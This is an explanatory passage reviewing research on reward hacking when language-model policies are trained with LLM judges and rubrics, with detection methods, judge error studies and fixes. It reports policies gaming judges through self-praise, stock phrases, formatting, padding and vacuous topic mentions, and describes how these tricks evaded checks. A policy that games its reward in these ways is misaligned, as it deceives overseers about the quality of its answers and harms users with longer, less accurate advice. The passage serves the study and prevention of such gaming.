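Without intervention, only 19 of the small policy's 174,760 answers matched any of the patterns, or about one every 36 training steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore mixed the patterns into the fine-tuning data at rates from 0.3% to 4% before reinforcement learning began. Gaming then developed in 12 of 36 main runs, and each time the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have predicted that pattern in 6 of the 12 runs, and the policy's own tendencies alone in 2. Patterns with twice the exposure took hold in roughly half the time.

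In one pair of smaller runs, the judge accepted one pattern 90% of the time and another 61% of the time. The second pattern still took hold first, because the policy wrote it several times as often.

Exposure predicts only the first exploit. Once most answers in a group use the same trick, GRPO mainly compares them with one another, and a second trick that the judge accepts more reliably can displace the first. Blocking the first trick may not delay exploitation for long. When Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with the winning pattern automatically rejected, another pattern took over after a delay of only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

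All of the gaming happened on hard problems. The vulnerable judges accepted only about a fifth of the policy's early answers to these problems, so a fake answer that passed scored well above its group's average and received roughly 2.6 times the advantage it would have received on an easy problem. This is a drawback of how GRPO scales rewards, because a policy also has the most to learn from hard problems.

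These experiments are limited because the policy had only 1.5 billion parameters, the researchers planted the patterns, and the rewards were pass or fail. Answering with a single bracket is also a cruder trick than ending a good answer with flattery. But planting errors in the judge has produced similar results. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, describes an experiment by Egashira and colleagues on arithmetic tasks. The damage depended on how often the policy produced the rewarded word at first and how much extra reward the word brought. Wrongly rewarding "python" cut accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%, but the policy never adopted a trigger that worked only half the time.

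So the rarity of a feature is the more likely explanation for the two CHERRL runs without gaming, as Wang and colleagues suggest. It may also explain some of the differences in onset that they attribute to the odds ratio. This explanation is also consistent with the self-praise in *OPD Before RL*, which may have come from the example answers.

### How fast a habit spreads

Wang and colleagues define discoverability as how soon a policy finds a bias and exploitability as how fast the behaviour then grows. In five of the six runs, all except format on VerInstruct, the share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of onset. On HealthBench the lexical habit went from 20% of answers to 60% in 18 steps, while the three-part format took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%.

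To find out why, the researchers prompted Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, 300 times per bias. It succeeded every time with the lexical bias, 98.7% of the time with tone and 95% with self-praise, but only 66% of the time with the format. They conclude that a feature spreads slowly when it is hard for the policy to produce.

The size of the bonus made almost no difference to this slow growth. With α at 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0, the format took between 140 and 143 steps to spread by the same amount. This is partly because GRPO's scaling cancels the size of a bonus among otherwise equal answers, so a bigger bonus helps mainly when it has to outweigh a difference in quality.

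The explanation is tentative, though, because there was only one hard feature and one slow run. A policy that can write the format two times out of three on request should be able to use it in more than 30% of its answers. The format may also have clashed with constraints in the VerInstruct prompts, which would have lowered the clean score. If difficulty slowed the habit, the protection probably shrinks as models improve. Every CHERRL run used the same 4-billion-parameter policy, and a larger one would presumably have little trouble with a three-part answer.

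### The damage to the policy

Wang and colleagues then tested the trained policies on standard benchmarks. HealthBench and IFBench, which measures instruction-following, are close to the training tasks. Arena-Hard is a general benchmark on which another model judges the answers.

| Training reward | HealthBench, after HealthBench training | Arena-Hard, same policy | IFBench, after VerInstruct training | Arena-Hard, same policy |
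|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 42.8 | 10.3 | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| Clean score only | 47.4 | 10.6 | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| With tone bias | 43.2 | 10.7 | no gaming | no gaming |
| With lexical bias | 44.4 | 10.5 | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| With format bias | no gaming | no gaming | 27.3 | 7.0 |
| With self-praise bias | 36.1 | 8.5 | 23.7 | 10.5 |

On HealthBench, the tone and lexical biases removed most of the benefit of training but left the policy slightly better than the starting model. Self-praise left it 6.7 points worse than the starting model. On VerInstruct, all three policies that gamed the judge scored well below the starting model.

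Self-praise did the most damage on both datasets and was the last bias to appear, so a developer who stopped a trial run at step 400 would have missed it.

Arena-Hard would have given little warning of these problems. Its scores barely changed after HealthBench training with the lexical or tone bias. After VerInstruct training, the policy with the self-praise habit scored 8 points lower on IFBench than the starting model, yet it beat the cleanly trained policy on Arena-Hard. Wang and colleagues suspect that the same tricks influenced the benchmark's own judge. Some of the Arena-Hard differences may be noise, since all the scores are close to 10, but a benchmark scored by a language model is a weak check on a policy that has learned to exploit a language-model judge.

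### Finding the onset from training logs

Outside CHERRL, developers have no clean score to compare with the reward. They do have logs of what the policy wrote and how the judge scored it. Wang and colleagues built a Reward Hacking Detection Agent to find the onset of gaming from these logs alone. It is a language model that can read answers from any training step, compute statistics, run Python code and keep notes on its hypotheses. It sees the prompts, rubrics, answers and total rewards, but not the bonus or the clean score. (Another approach to detection uses the probabilities that the policy itself assigns to its words.)

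In its successful runs, the agent usually compares early answers with late ones and picks out a suspicious change, such as more answers ending with "feel free to ask". It measures how common the phrase is at several points in between, samples more densely where it starts to become more frequent, and reports a step with the evidence for it.

The researchers compared it with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, which had the same logs and could write its own scripts. They also tried a simple monitor that read the policy's reasoning and answers at 16 evenly spaced steps, three examples at a time, without seeing the scores. Each error in the table is the distance from the reference onset in training steps, summed over the runs where the detector raised an alert.

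| Detector | Total error | Error outside the onset range | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-Plus | 120 | 11 | 0 |
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-Plus | 198 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 269 | 86 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 274 | 224 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 420 | 329 | 0 |
| Reasoning monitor, Qwen3.5-Plus | 217 | 172 | 3 |

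The best version of the agent was off by 20 steps per run on average. Most of that error came from the format bias, whose onset is itself uncertain by more than 100 steps. The fairest comparison is between the agent and Claude Code running on the same Qwen model, and it suggests that the search procedure helps. The simple monitor had a harder task because its samples were far apart and it had no scores to use.

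Several of the large errors came from mistaking an ordinary change in style for gaming. On the HealthBench self-praise run, Haiku flagged longer answers as gaming at step 158, some 300 steps early. Opus made much the same mistake with Markdown formatting on the VerInstruct format run. Wang and colleagues' own agent, running on an older Qwen model, instead dated the gaming too late on the VerInstruct lexical run. It looked mainly at the first and last checkpoints and correctly detected gaming, but dated it to step 631 instead of 116.

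All six runs in the comparison contained gaming, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a healthy run. Each run also had only one planted bias, with a large reward attached, which should make the change easier to spot than a mixture of weaker natural biases. Even so, the agent sometimes found the right step but misidentified the cause. On the HealthBench self-praise run, the Qwen3.5-397B version was off by one step but blamed a formatting template instead of self-praise. Its step estimate would be good enough for choosing a checkpoint to return to, but a developer who used its diagnosis to fix the judge would have corrected the wrong bias.

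## Criteria that the judge misreads

Wang and colleagues could track the biases in CHERRL because they had planted them one at a time. Ordinary judges make mistakes that nobody planted, and when they grade against a rubric, many of these mistakes concern content. For example, a judge might pass an answer that only mentions a drug's side effects when the criterion asks for an explanation of them. A search for suspicious phrases would probably miss this kind of gaming, because the wrongly credited words differ from prompt to prompt.

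Mahmoud and colleagues measured how such mistakes grow during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. In each subject, one run used a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, with all other settings the same. The rubrics averaged 26 criteria in a sample of 500 prompts. The panel of reference judges was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

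Before training, the researchers compared the two judges with the panel's majority vote on the policy's answers. The table gives percentages of all criteria.

| Training judge | Subject | Agrees with the panel | Credits what the panel rejects | Rejects what the panel credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | 82.9 | 10.3 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | 92.1 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
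| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 |

Both judges gave undeserved credit more often than they withheld deserved credit. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open model, was a worse candidate than GPT-4o-mini, wrongly crediting 37.1% of the medical criteria.

### The exploitation rate

As a policy trains, its judge credits more and more criteria, some because the answers have improved and some by mistake. The exploitation rate is the share of newly credited criteria, by weight, that the panel rejects:

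$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

Here *w* is a criterion's weight. *N* is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but didn't at the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier, and 0 otherwise. *J* is 1 if all three panel members reject the criterion. The sums run over every criterion for 300 test prompts. This made-up example has only four criteria:

| Criterion (weight) | Training judge, step 100 | Training judge, step 125 | Panel members who accept it, step 125 |
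|---|---|---|---|
| States the maximum daily dose (5) | No | Yes | 3 |
| Explains why alcohol raises the risk (4) | No | Yes | 0 |
| Names two signs of an overdose (3) | No | Yes | 1 |
| Warns about other medicines with the same ingredient (3) | Yes | Yes | 0 |

The newly credited criteria have a total weight of 5 + 4 + 3 = 12. Only the one about alcohol, with a weight of 4, counts as incorrect, so the rate is 4/12, or 33%. The criterion about signs of an overdose doesn't count because one panel member accepted it, which makes the measure conservative. The warning about other medicines is also a false credit, but it isn't new, so it doesn't reflect what the policy has just learned.

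Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

The starting level of 39% is weak evidence of gaming. The panel accepted only about a quarter of the medical criteria at first, so if GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited another 10%, those mistakes would make up roughly a third of everything it credited. The same rough calculation for GPT-OSS-120B gives about 18%, and its rate stayed there. GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge, therefore seems to have kept making its ordinary mistakes, while mistakes made up a growing share of the new credit from GPT-4o-mini. Part of that rise may have come from the policy no longer improving, since it could then gain new credit only through the judge's mistakes.

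The panel's scores support this reading. With the weak medical judge, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then levelled off and was 0.36 at step 450, while the training judge's reward kept rising.

HealthBench, which has its own rubrics and judge, provides a further check. On 1,000 of its prompts, the policy trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues put this loss at 25% of the gain, but their scores work out to 19%. The policy trained with the strong judge peaked at 31.9% at step 350 and was at 31.6% by step 450. Training with the weak judge therefore produced about 60% as much improvement by step 450 as training with the strong judge, but the steps after 200, more than half of the run, brought no further gain.

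Larger policies behaved similarly. The researchers repeated the weak medical run with the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, and in both the exploitation rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The larger policies wrote better answers by the panel's standard, but false credits made up just as large a share of their new gains. The 32-billion-parameter run is a less clear case of reward hacking because the panel's reward was highest at the last checkpoint, step 400.

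Each setting had only one training run, so nobody knows how much the results would vary with a different random seed. The rise is unlikely to be a fluke, because it appeared in both subjects and at all three sizes, but the step at which quality peaks could easily differ in another run.

### Three ways to misread a criterion

Mahmoud and colleagues then classified the judges' errors. For each of 53,447 incorrect credits from the four main runs, they gave GPT-5.4 the criterion, the training judge's reason for accepting it and the panel's reasons for rejecting it. GPT-5.4 described the failure in one sentence without mentioning the subject matter, and a smaller model sorted the sentences into types. The examples in this table are invented.

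| Type of error | Share | Criterion | What the answer contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | Recommends an iron test and explains why it should come before supplements | "Ask your doctor for an iron test." |
| Inferring unstated content | 34.6% | States that antibiotics don't help with a cold | "Most colds clear up with rest and fluids." |
| Accepting a loose topical match | 29.4% | States that the vaccine's protection fades after about ten years | "Protection varies, so keep your vaccination records up to date." |

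In nearly all the compound errors, the criterion joined two requirements and the answer met only one. Judges seldom miscounted when a criterion asked for a certain number of items. In about half of the inferred-content cases, the answer made the main claim but left out a reason, contrast or qualification that the criterion required. These cases closely resemble compound errors, so the even split between the types partly depends on how the classifier distinguished them.

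The grading prompt already included an instruction to mark a criterion as unmet unless the answer met every part of it. GPT-4o-mini often failed to follow this instruction, and repeating it more firmly might not help much.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the errors reflect basic limits of checking rubrics with language models. The mixes may look similar partly because GPT-5.4 described every failure and may tend to explain different mistakes in the same terms. Both judges also graded the same rubrics, so they had the same compound criteria to misread.

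All three errors let a policy earn full credit for an explanation by just mentioning the topic. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls this "vacuous credit". GRPO then reinforces generic statements, like the vague line about doctors in the painkiller example. Mentioning a topic also takes fewer words than explaining it, so a policy with limited space can earn more points by mentioning five topics than by explaining one.

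### Grading many criteria at once

Splitting compound criteria into separate ones could prevent the largest group of errors. It also makes the rubric longer, and a judge may treat a criterion differently when it is part of a long list.

Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested whether judges apply a rule differently when it appears in a long list. They used 57 rules simplified from the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for how its models should behave. Six judges, including GPT-OSS-120B, decided whether an AI's replies in 500 scenarios broke the rules. They judged each rule in a separate call and also judged all 57 in a single call, with a verdict on every rule. Depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of the rules had significantly different violation rates in the two settings. In almost all of these cases,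 the judge found fewer violations when it was given all 57 rules together.

In one scenario from Liao and colleagues, a user who felt "a bit buzzed" asked about taking the wheel from a drunker driver, and the AI urged them to switch seats immediately. GPT-OSS-120B flagged a violation when given only the rule against encouraging illicit behaviour, but when it was given all 57 rules, its reasoning described the reply as encouraging safe behaviour.

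A more lenient verdict isn't always less accurate. Many of the large shifts involved rules such as "Be creative" and "Be warm", and a judge given only one of these rules may too readily fault a plain, factual reply. The study has no correct answers to show which verdict was better.

An LLM judge may reach one verdict when it checks a list of rules together and a conflicting one when it checks each rule separately. Liao and colleagues call this multi-rule inconsistency. Typically, the judge finds no violation when it checks the rules together but finds one when it checks them one at a time. This happened in roughly 10% to 30% of scenarios with two rules and 40% to 80% with all 57.

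Some of that increase occurs because more rules give the judge more chances to flag one wrongly. Suppose a judge checks each rule separately and wrongly flags 2% of them at random. It would find at least one violation in 4% of harmless scenarios with two rules, and in 68% with 57. The shifts on individual rules are therefore better evidence than the overall increase that a long list changes how a judge reads each rule.

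Making the judge check each rule before giving an overall verdict reduced inconsistency in three judges but increased it in two. Training Gemma-4-31B to match its own separate verdicts cut its inconsistency rate from 71% to 38%. Rewriting the rules to state exceptions and priorities also helped.

In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, both the training judges and the panel graded the whole rubric in one call. If the leniency that Liao and colleagues found with rules also occurs with rubrics, grading this way adds false credits, and more of them as rubrics grow longer. This is an inference, because they tested general rules of conduct and did not train a policy on the verdicts.

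More direct tests of rubric grading give mixed results. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that two judges were 7 to 12 percentage points more accurate when they graded each criterion in its own call. The benchmark probably exaggerates the difference, because the way it was built selects cases that are hard to grade in one call. The researchers had four models grade whole checklists, kept only the criteria on which the models disagreed, and derived the correct labels from closer checks of individual criteria.

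*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares grading criteria separately with grading them together on HealthBench. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 89% of criteria, but every verdict matched for only 36% of answers. Chance variation can't explain this, since the judges gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when they repeated the same grading. However, grading together didn't clearly make the verdicts less accurate. Qwen3-32B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 83.0% of criteria when grading separately and 81.5% when grading together, while the smaller Qwen3-8B agreed more often when grading together. In an example that the paper examines in detail, grading together raised one score and lowered another.

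Mahmoud and colleagues also tried grading each medical criterion separately, and agreement with human experts changed by less than 1.5 points. Grading all the criteria in one call is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap between their weak and strong judges.

A judge's general impression of an answer may also affect its verdicts on particular criteria, which researchers call a halo effect. In a test of essay grading, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that scoring each dimension in a separate call halved this effect. A halo effect could help a policy game a rubric, because doing well on the easy criteria would raise its scores on the hard ones. But with 16 rollouts per prompt and 26 criteria, scoring each criterion separately during training takes 416 calls per prompt instead of 16. None of these studies compared policies trained with separate calls to policies trained with a single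 call, so it isn't clear how much gaming the extra calls would prevent.

### How reliable is the panel?

The exploitation rate depends on the panel being right when it rejects a criterion. To check this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with those of medical and science experts, using about 3,200 verdicts per subject. They measured accuracy with macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally and has a maximum of 100. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80 in both subjects, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

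The strong training judge therefore agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did. When the panel rejects a credit that this judge gave, the judge may be right, so some of the 15% to 28% exploitation under GPT-OSS-120B could be the panel's error. Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because they count only unanimous rejections, but that holds only if unanimous rejections are nearly always correct.

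GPT-4o-mini scored only three to seven points below the panel members on this test, yet it was far easier to exploit in training. The test used a fixed set of answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and as with the judges in *Writing-Zero*, accuracy on a fixed set poorly predicted how well the judge resisted exploitation in training.

Using models from three companies gives limited protection against misread criteria, because the models can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared several judges with human labels and examined the most confident errors of Jev, a cheap classifier that grades criteria without writing any reasoning. In those cases, language-model judges from three companies gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, although independent errors would have matched only about half the time. More expensive models from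 the same companies repeated those errors.

A panel that shares a training judge's mistakes will miss some gaming, and it could also reject answers that people would accept. Rao and Callison-Burch found that Jev and all the language-model judges gave lower average scores than people did on six of seven sets of tasks with graded scales. But constant strictness alone can't easily explain a rise from 39% to 65%.

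### A warning sign from the policy itself

The panel also needs a lot of compute, since three frontier models must grade every test answer at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues propose the self-internalisation gap, a measure that needs less compute because it uses only the policy and the rubrics.

It relies on the fact that a policy writes much better answers when it can read the rubric. Before any training, the 7-billion-parameter policy earned 0.75 from the panel on medical prompts with the rubric in its instructions and 0.25 without it. The researchers sample ten answers to each of 300 test prompts with the rubric visible. They then calculate how probable the policy finds those same answers with the rubric and without it:

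$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left(\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\right)$$

Here ℓ is the average natural logarithm of the probability that the policy assigns to each token (a word or part of a word). The gap is normally negative because the answers are less probable without the rubric. A gap of −0.4 means that each token is typically about 67% as probable without the rubric as with it, and a gap of −0.2 means about 82%.

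If training teaches the policy to do what the rubric asks, the gap between the answers it writes without seeing the rubric and those it writes from the rubric should shrink towards zero. If the policy is instead learning to exploit the judge's mistakes, the gap will stop shrinking or will widen.

This happened in both runs with the weak judge, while the gap kept closing in both runs with the strong one. Within each of the four runs, the gap and the panel's reward had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97. Two measures that both improve early in training will often correlate highly, so the timing of their best values is a stricter test. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest reward. The training judge's reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so stopping at its peak would not have ended any run much earlier.

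The measure would fail if the answers written from the rubric got worse during training, because the gap could then close without any improvement. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this in the two weak-judge runs and found that the panel's scores for those answers stayed high. They also considered whether longer, more formulaic answers might close the gap. Answers grew more under the weak judge than under the strong one (4.1 versus 2.8 times as long in medicine), but the gap closed less.

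Stopping early improved quality only slightly. For the three sizes of policy trained with the weak medical judge, the checkpoint with the smallest gap was at most 0.13 percentage points below the panel's best, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for the checkpoint that the training judge scored highest. A developer who stopped early would also save computing time and learn that the judge needed replacing, but would still have to find out which criteria it was misreading.

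Using the gap as a measure also assumes that the rubric fully describes a good answer. A policy can close the gap by learning to meet every criterion in a flawed rubric. The same study found serious faults that its rubrics didn't cover, even in answers from a policy trained with the strong judge.

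## Qualities that the rubric leaves out

A judge that applies every criterion correctly can still give a worse answer the higher score, because it checks only what the rubric lists. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) calls this rubric defect "Missing Criteria", meaning that the prompt implies a requirement that a grader could check, but no criterion covers it.

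Suppose someone who takes lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, asks whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore back. Answer A is three sentences long. It advises against ibuprofen, gives two reasons and recommends paracetamol instead. Answer B fills a page. It opens with general facts about back pain, makes the same points as A, and adds tips on stretching, sleep and stress and a reminder to see a doctor. It also states that the two drugs are safe together if taken four hours apart, which is false and could do harm. Here is a made-up rubric for the question:

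| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| States that the combination can harm the kidneys | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Names a safer painkiller | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Advises consulting a doctor or pharmacist | 2 | No | Yes |
| Suggests a treatment other than drugs | 1 | No | Yes |

A earns 12 of 15 points, or 0.80, and B earns 1.00. Although every verdict is correct, GRPO would reinforce B, including its false claim.

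### Preferred with the rubric, rejected without it

Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar pattern in the medical policy they trained with their strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. They had the reference panel compare this policy's answers with the base model's on 500 prompts. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged without the rubric, they preferred the base model on 78.4%. Excluding ties, removing the rubric changed the panel's preference from the trained policy to the base model on 304 of 432 prompts, and from the base model to the trained policy on only 8.

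Without the rubric, the judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall:

| Quality | Base model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The policy improved only in completeness, which is also what a list of required contents measures most directly.

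A stronger training judge reduced the drop in overall rating but didn't eliminate it. In a separate comparison of all four runs, the rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Even the policy whose rating fell least won only 37.6% of its comparisons with the base model.

The effect was also much weaker on HealthBench prompts, where the panel without a rubric preferred the base model in 57% of untied comparisons and the overall rating fell by only 0.24. Answer length is a likelier reason than HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which Mahmoud and colleagues link to the weaker effect. Answers to HealthBench prompts grew to only 1.7 times their original length, compared with 2.8 times on the other prompts. The rubrics can't explain the ratings, because the policy never trained on them and these judges never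 saw them.

### Presence and absence criteria

To explain the disagreement, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort all 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts by what the judge has to check. Presence criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, carry 90.2% of the weight. Absence criteria, which penalise errors or unwanted content, carry 8.6%. The rest fit neither group. The last two rows of this table are absence criteria.

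| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| No forbidden content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| No factual errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

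Overall, the answers met more of the presence criteria (42.5%, up from 27.6%) but slightly fewer of the absence criteria (49.6%, down from 51.6%). The policy was still far from a perfect score, so answers can get worse long before a policy reaches one.

Safety disclaimers increased the most, and they are among the easiest things to add because one stock sentence is often enough. But the judges without a rubric rated the answers slightly less safe than before.

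The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the answers contained more incorrect claims. The researchers followed 200 prompts through eight checkpoints and found that when the answers to a prompt met more presence criteria, they also tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were wrong showed no such relationship (−0.01).

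So the policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly by making more claims. The judges rated factual correctness by counting errors, so an answer with one or two minor errors scored 5 and one with three or four scored 3. If one claim in ten is wrong, an answer with 10 claims has one error and an answer with 30 has three. The fall in factual correctness therefore also partly reflects length, although three false statements in a medical answer are still a real problem.

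### Adding the missing penalties

Three negative criteria would catch the faults in answer B about ibuprofen:

- Gives false or unsafe medical advice (−6).
- Delays the answer with general information (−3).
- Gives advice unrelated to the back pain or the two drugs (−3).

Under the formula that gives credit for avoiding faults, A now earns 24 of 27 points (0.89) and B earns 15 (0.56). The weights matter as much as the wording. If the three penalties had the same share of the weight as absence criteria had in the medical rubrics, they would total only 1.4 points, and B would still win by 0.91 to 0.82. A wins only if the penalties total more than 3 points, about 17% of the weight.

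The first criterion is also hard to apply, because it requires knowing that spacing the doses doesn't make them safe. "Recommends taking the drugs a few hours apart" would be much easier to check, but the rubric's writer would have had to predict that mistake. A writer can list the five or ten facts a good answer needs, but not every false statement a policy might produce.

A yes-or-no criterion also can't show how bad a fault is. Nearly two thirds of the base model's answers already failed the criteria on factual errors, and once an answer fails for one error, four more don't lower its score. Padding, by contrast, is easy to measure. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), for instance, gives HealthBench scores with a deduction that grows with every character beyond 2,000.

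### Do the missing penalties cause the decline?

Mahmoud and colleagues concede that their evidence is correlational. They didn't retrain with different rubrics, so something else about the training could have made the answers longer and worse.

Later experiments by other researchers come closer to testing the cause. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes one that required no training. The researchers edited a base model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how a standard medical rubric reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending an unnecessary, high-risk test changed it by 0.3 points, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9. Both changes were no larger than noise, since a paraphrase that kept the meaning moved the reward by 1.1 points.

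After Qwen3-4B was trained on medical rubrics, its score on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a set of criteria that physicians had written to check whether an answer gets the main decision right fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria that applied, one of which required that the answer not bury the advice to seek care.

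The second score rose from 26.0 to 34.2 when every rubric was given one more criterion, that the response should answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. This supports the idea that leaving qualities out of a rubric does harm, though the new criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria test.

However, the researchers blame the way rubrics add up points more than what they leave out. When points are summed, a policy that misses the crucial decision can make up the loss by meeting easy, less important criteria. The researchers grouped the original criteria without rewording them and gave credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group. This raised the score to 34.9, about as much as adding the extra criterion did. Both explanations are probably partly right, since combining new groupings with the extra criterion raised the score to 43.1, though that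 is still well below the untrained model's 54.1. Answer length alone explains little of the drop, because a tighter limit that made answers 42% shorter left the score at 27.1.

*Eat Your Precision* tests a more direct remedy, using the same base model and medical prompts as Mahmoud and colleagues. It treats a rubric score as recall, the share of the desired content that an answer covers, and adds a measure of precision, the share of its sentences that are both necessary and correct. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of the two:

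$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\beta^2\,\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

With equal weighting (β = 1), an answer that meets every criterion but has only one useful sentence in four gets a reward of 0.40. A low score on either measure lowers the reward substantially, so a policy can't make up for padding by covering more topics.

The trained policy won 10.6% of comparisons against the base model with the ordinary rubric reward and 68.0% with the new reward. The new reward also produced much shorter answers that covered about as much of the rubric. This is fairly strong evidence that the missing penalties caused much of the decline. The comparison used the same judging instructions as Mahmoud and colleagues, which cover correctness and conciseness, the qualities that the new reward targets. That overlap could have favored the new policy, but it is less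 of a concern because the policy also remained ahead when the researchers tried other instructions.

### Judges without a rubric have biases too

The panel's preference for the base model is only as reliable as its judgment without a rubric. The judges may simply have penalized long answers, and their instructions partly support this explanation. The instructions included conciseness and relevance as criteria, and required a long list with several errors to score below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Some of the disagreement with the rubric therefore came from the instructions.

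Each of the three judge models preferred the base model's shorter answers on 68% to 73% of prompts, even though judges' usual bias towards length would have helped the trained policy.

Judges without a rubric can disagree with each other, which is a more serious problem. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges compared base models with policies trained on rubrics in four subjects. The table shows how often each judge preferred the base model, excluding ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers.

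| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In science the two judges reached opposite conclusions about the same answers. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro checked the trained policy's answers for redundancy separately, it failed almost all of those it had preferred, so it did detect the padding. But it gave completeness more weight when it compared whole answers. Medicine is the only subject in which both judges clearly favoured the base model. Both strongly favoured the trained policy in writing, so incomplete rubrics evidently don't make answers worse in every field.

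Expert readers could help settle the medical case, because they can recognise false or dangerous advice that the judges may miss. But Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with experts only on individual criteria, not on whole answers.

Asking experts which answer they prefer may not be enough. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 blind comparisons of medical answers by at least 736 clinicians, who also rated the answers for accuracy and harmlessness. Length, clarity and completeness together explained slightly more of the clinicians' preferences than accuracy and harmlessness did. The most preferred model failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 5.0% for the model in third place, though the models didn't all answer the same questions. The finding sounds worse than it is because Elhassan and colleagues class clarity and completeness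 as surface features, when both matter to patients.

Experts also disagree with one another. In *ClinAlign* (2026), three physicians judging the same medical answers were unanimous in only 55.2% of cases. A good test would therefore have several clinicians read each pair without seeing the rubric or the models' names, and mark false and harmful statements before choosing the better answer. These marks would show whether the trained policy's long answers endanger patients or are mainly tedious to read.

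### ImpossibleRubrics

Language models write many of the rubrics that developers use in training, so the reward can leave out qualities that the model overlooks. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether model-written rubrics give credit for admitting that the evidence can't answer a question.

Each of the 169 tasks has a few documents and a question that calls for a firm conclusion the documents don't support. In some tasks the evidence is too thin, and in others the sources conflict or the question rests on a false premise. Each task also has a certificate, which lists the claims an honest answer may and may not make. The model that writes the rubric is not given the certificate.

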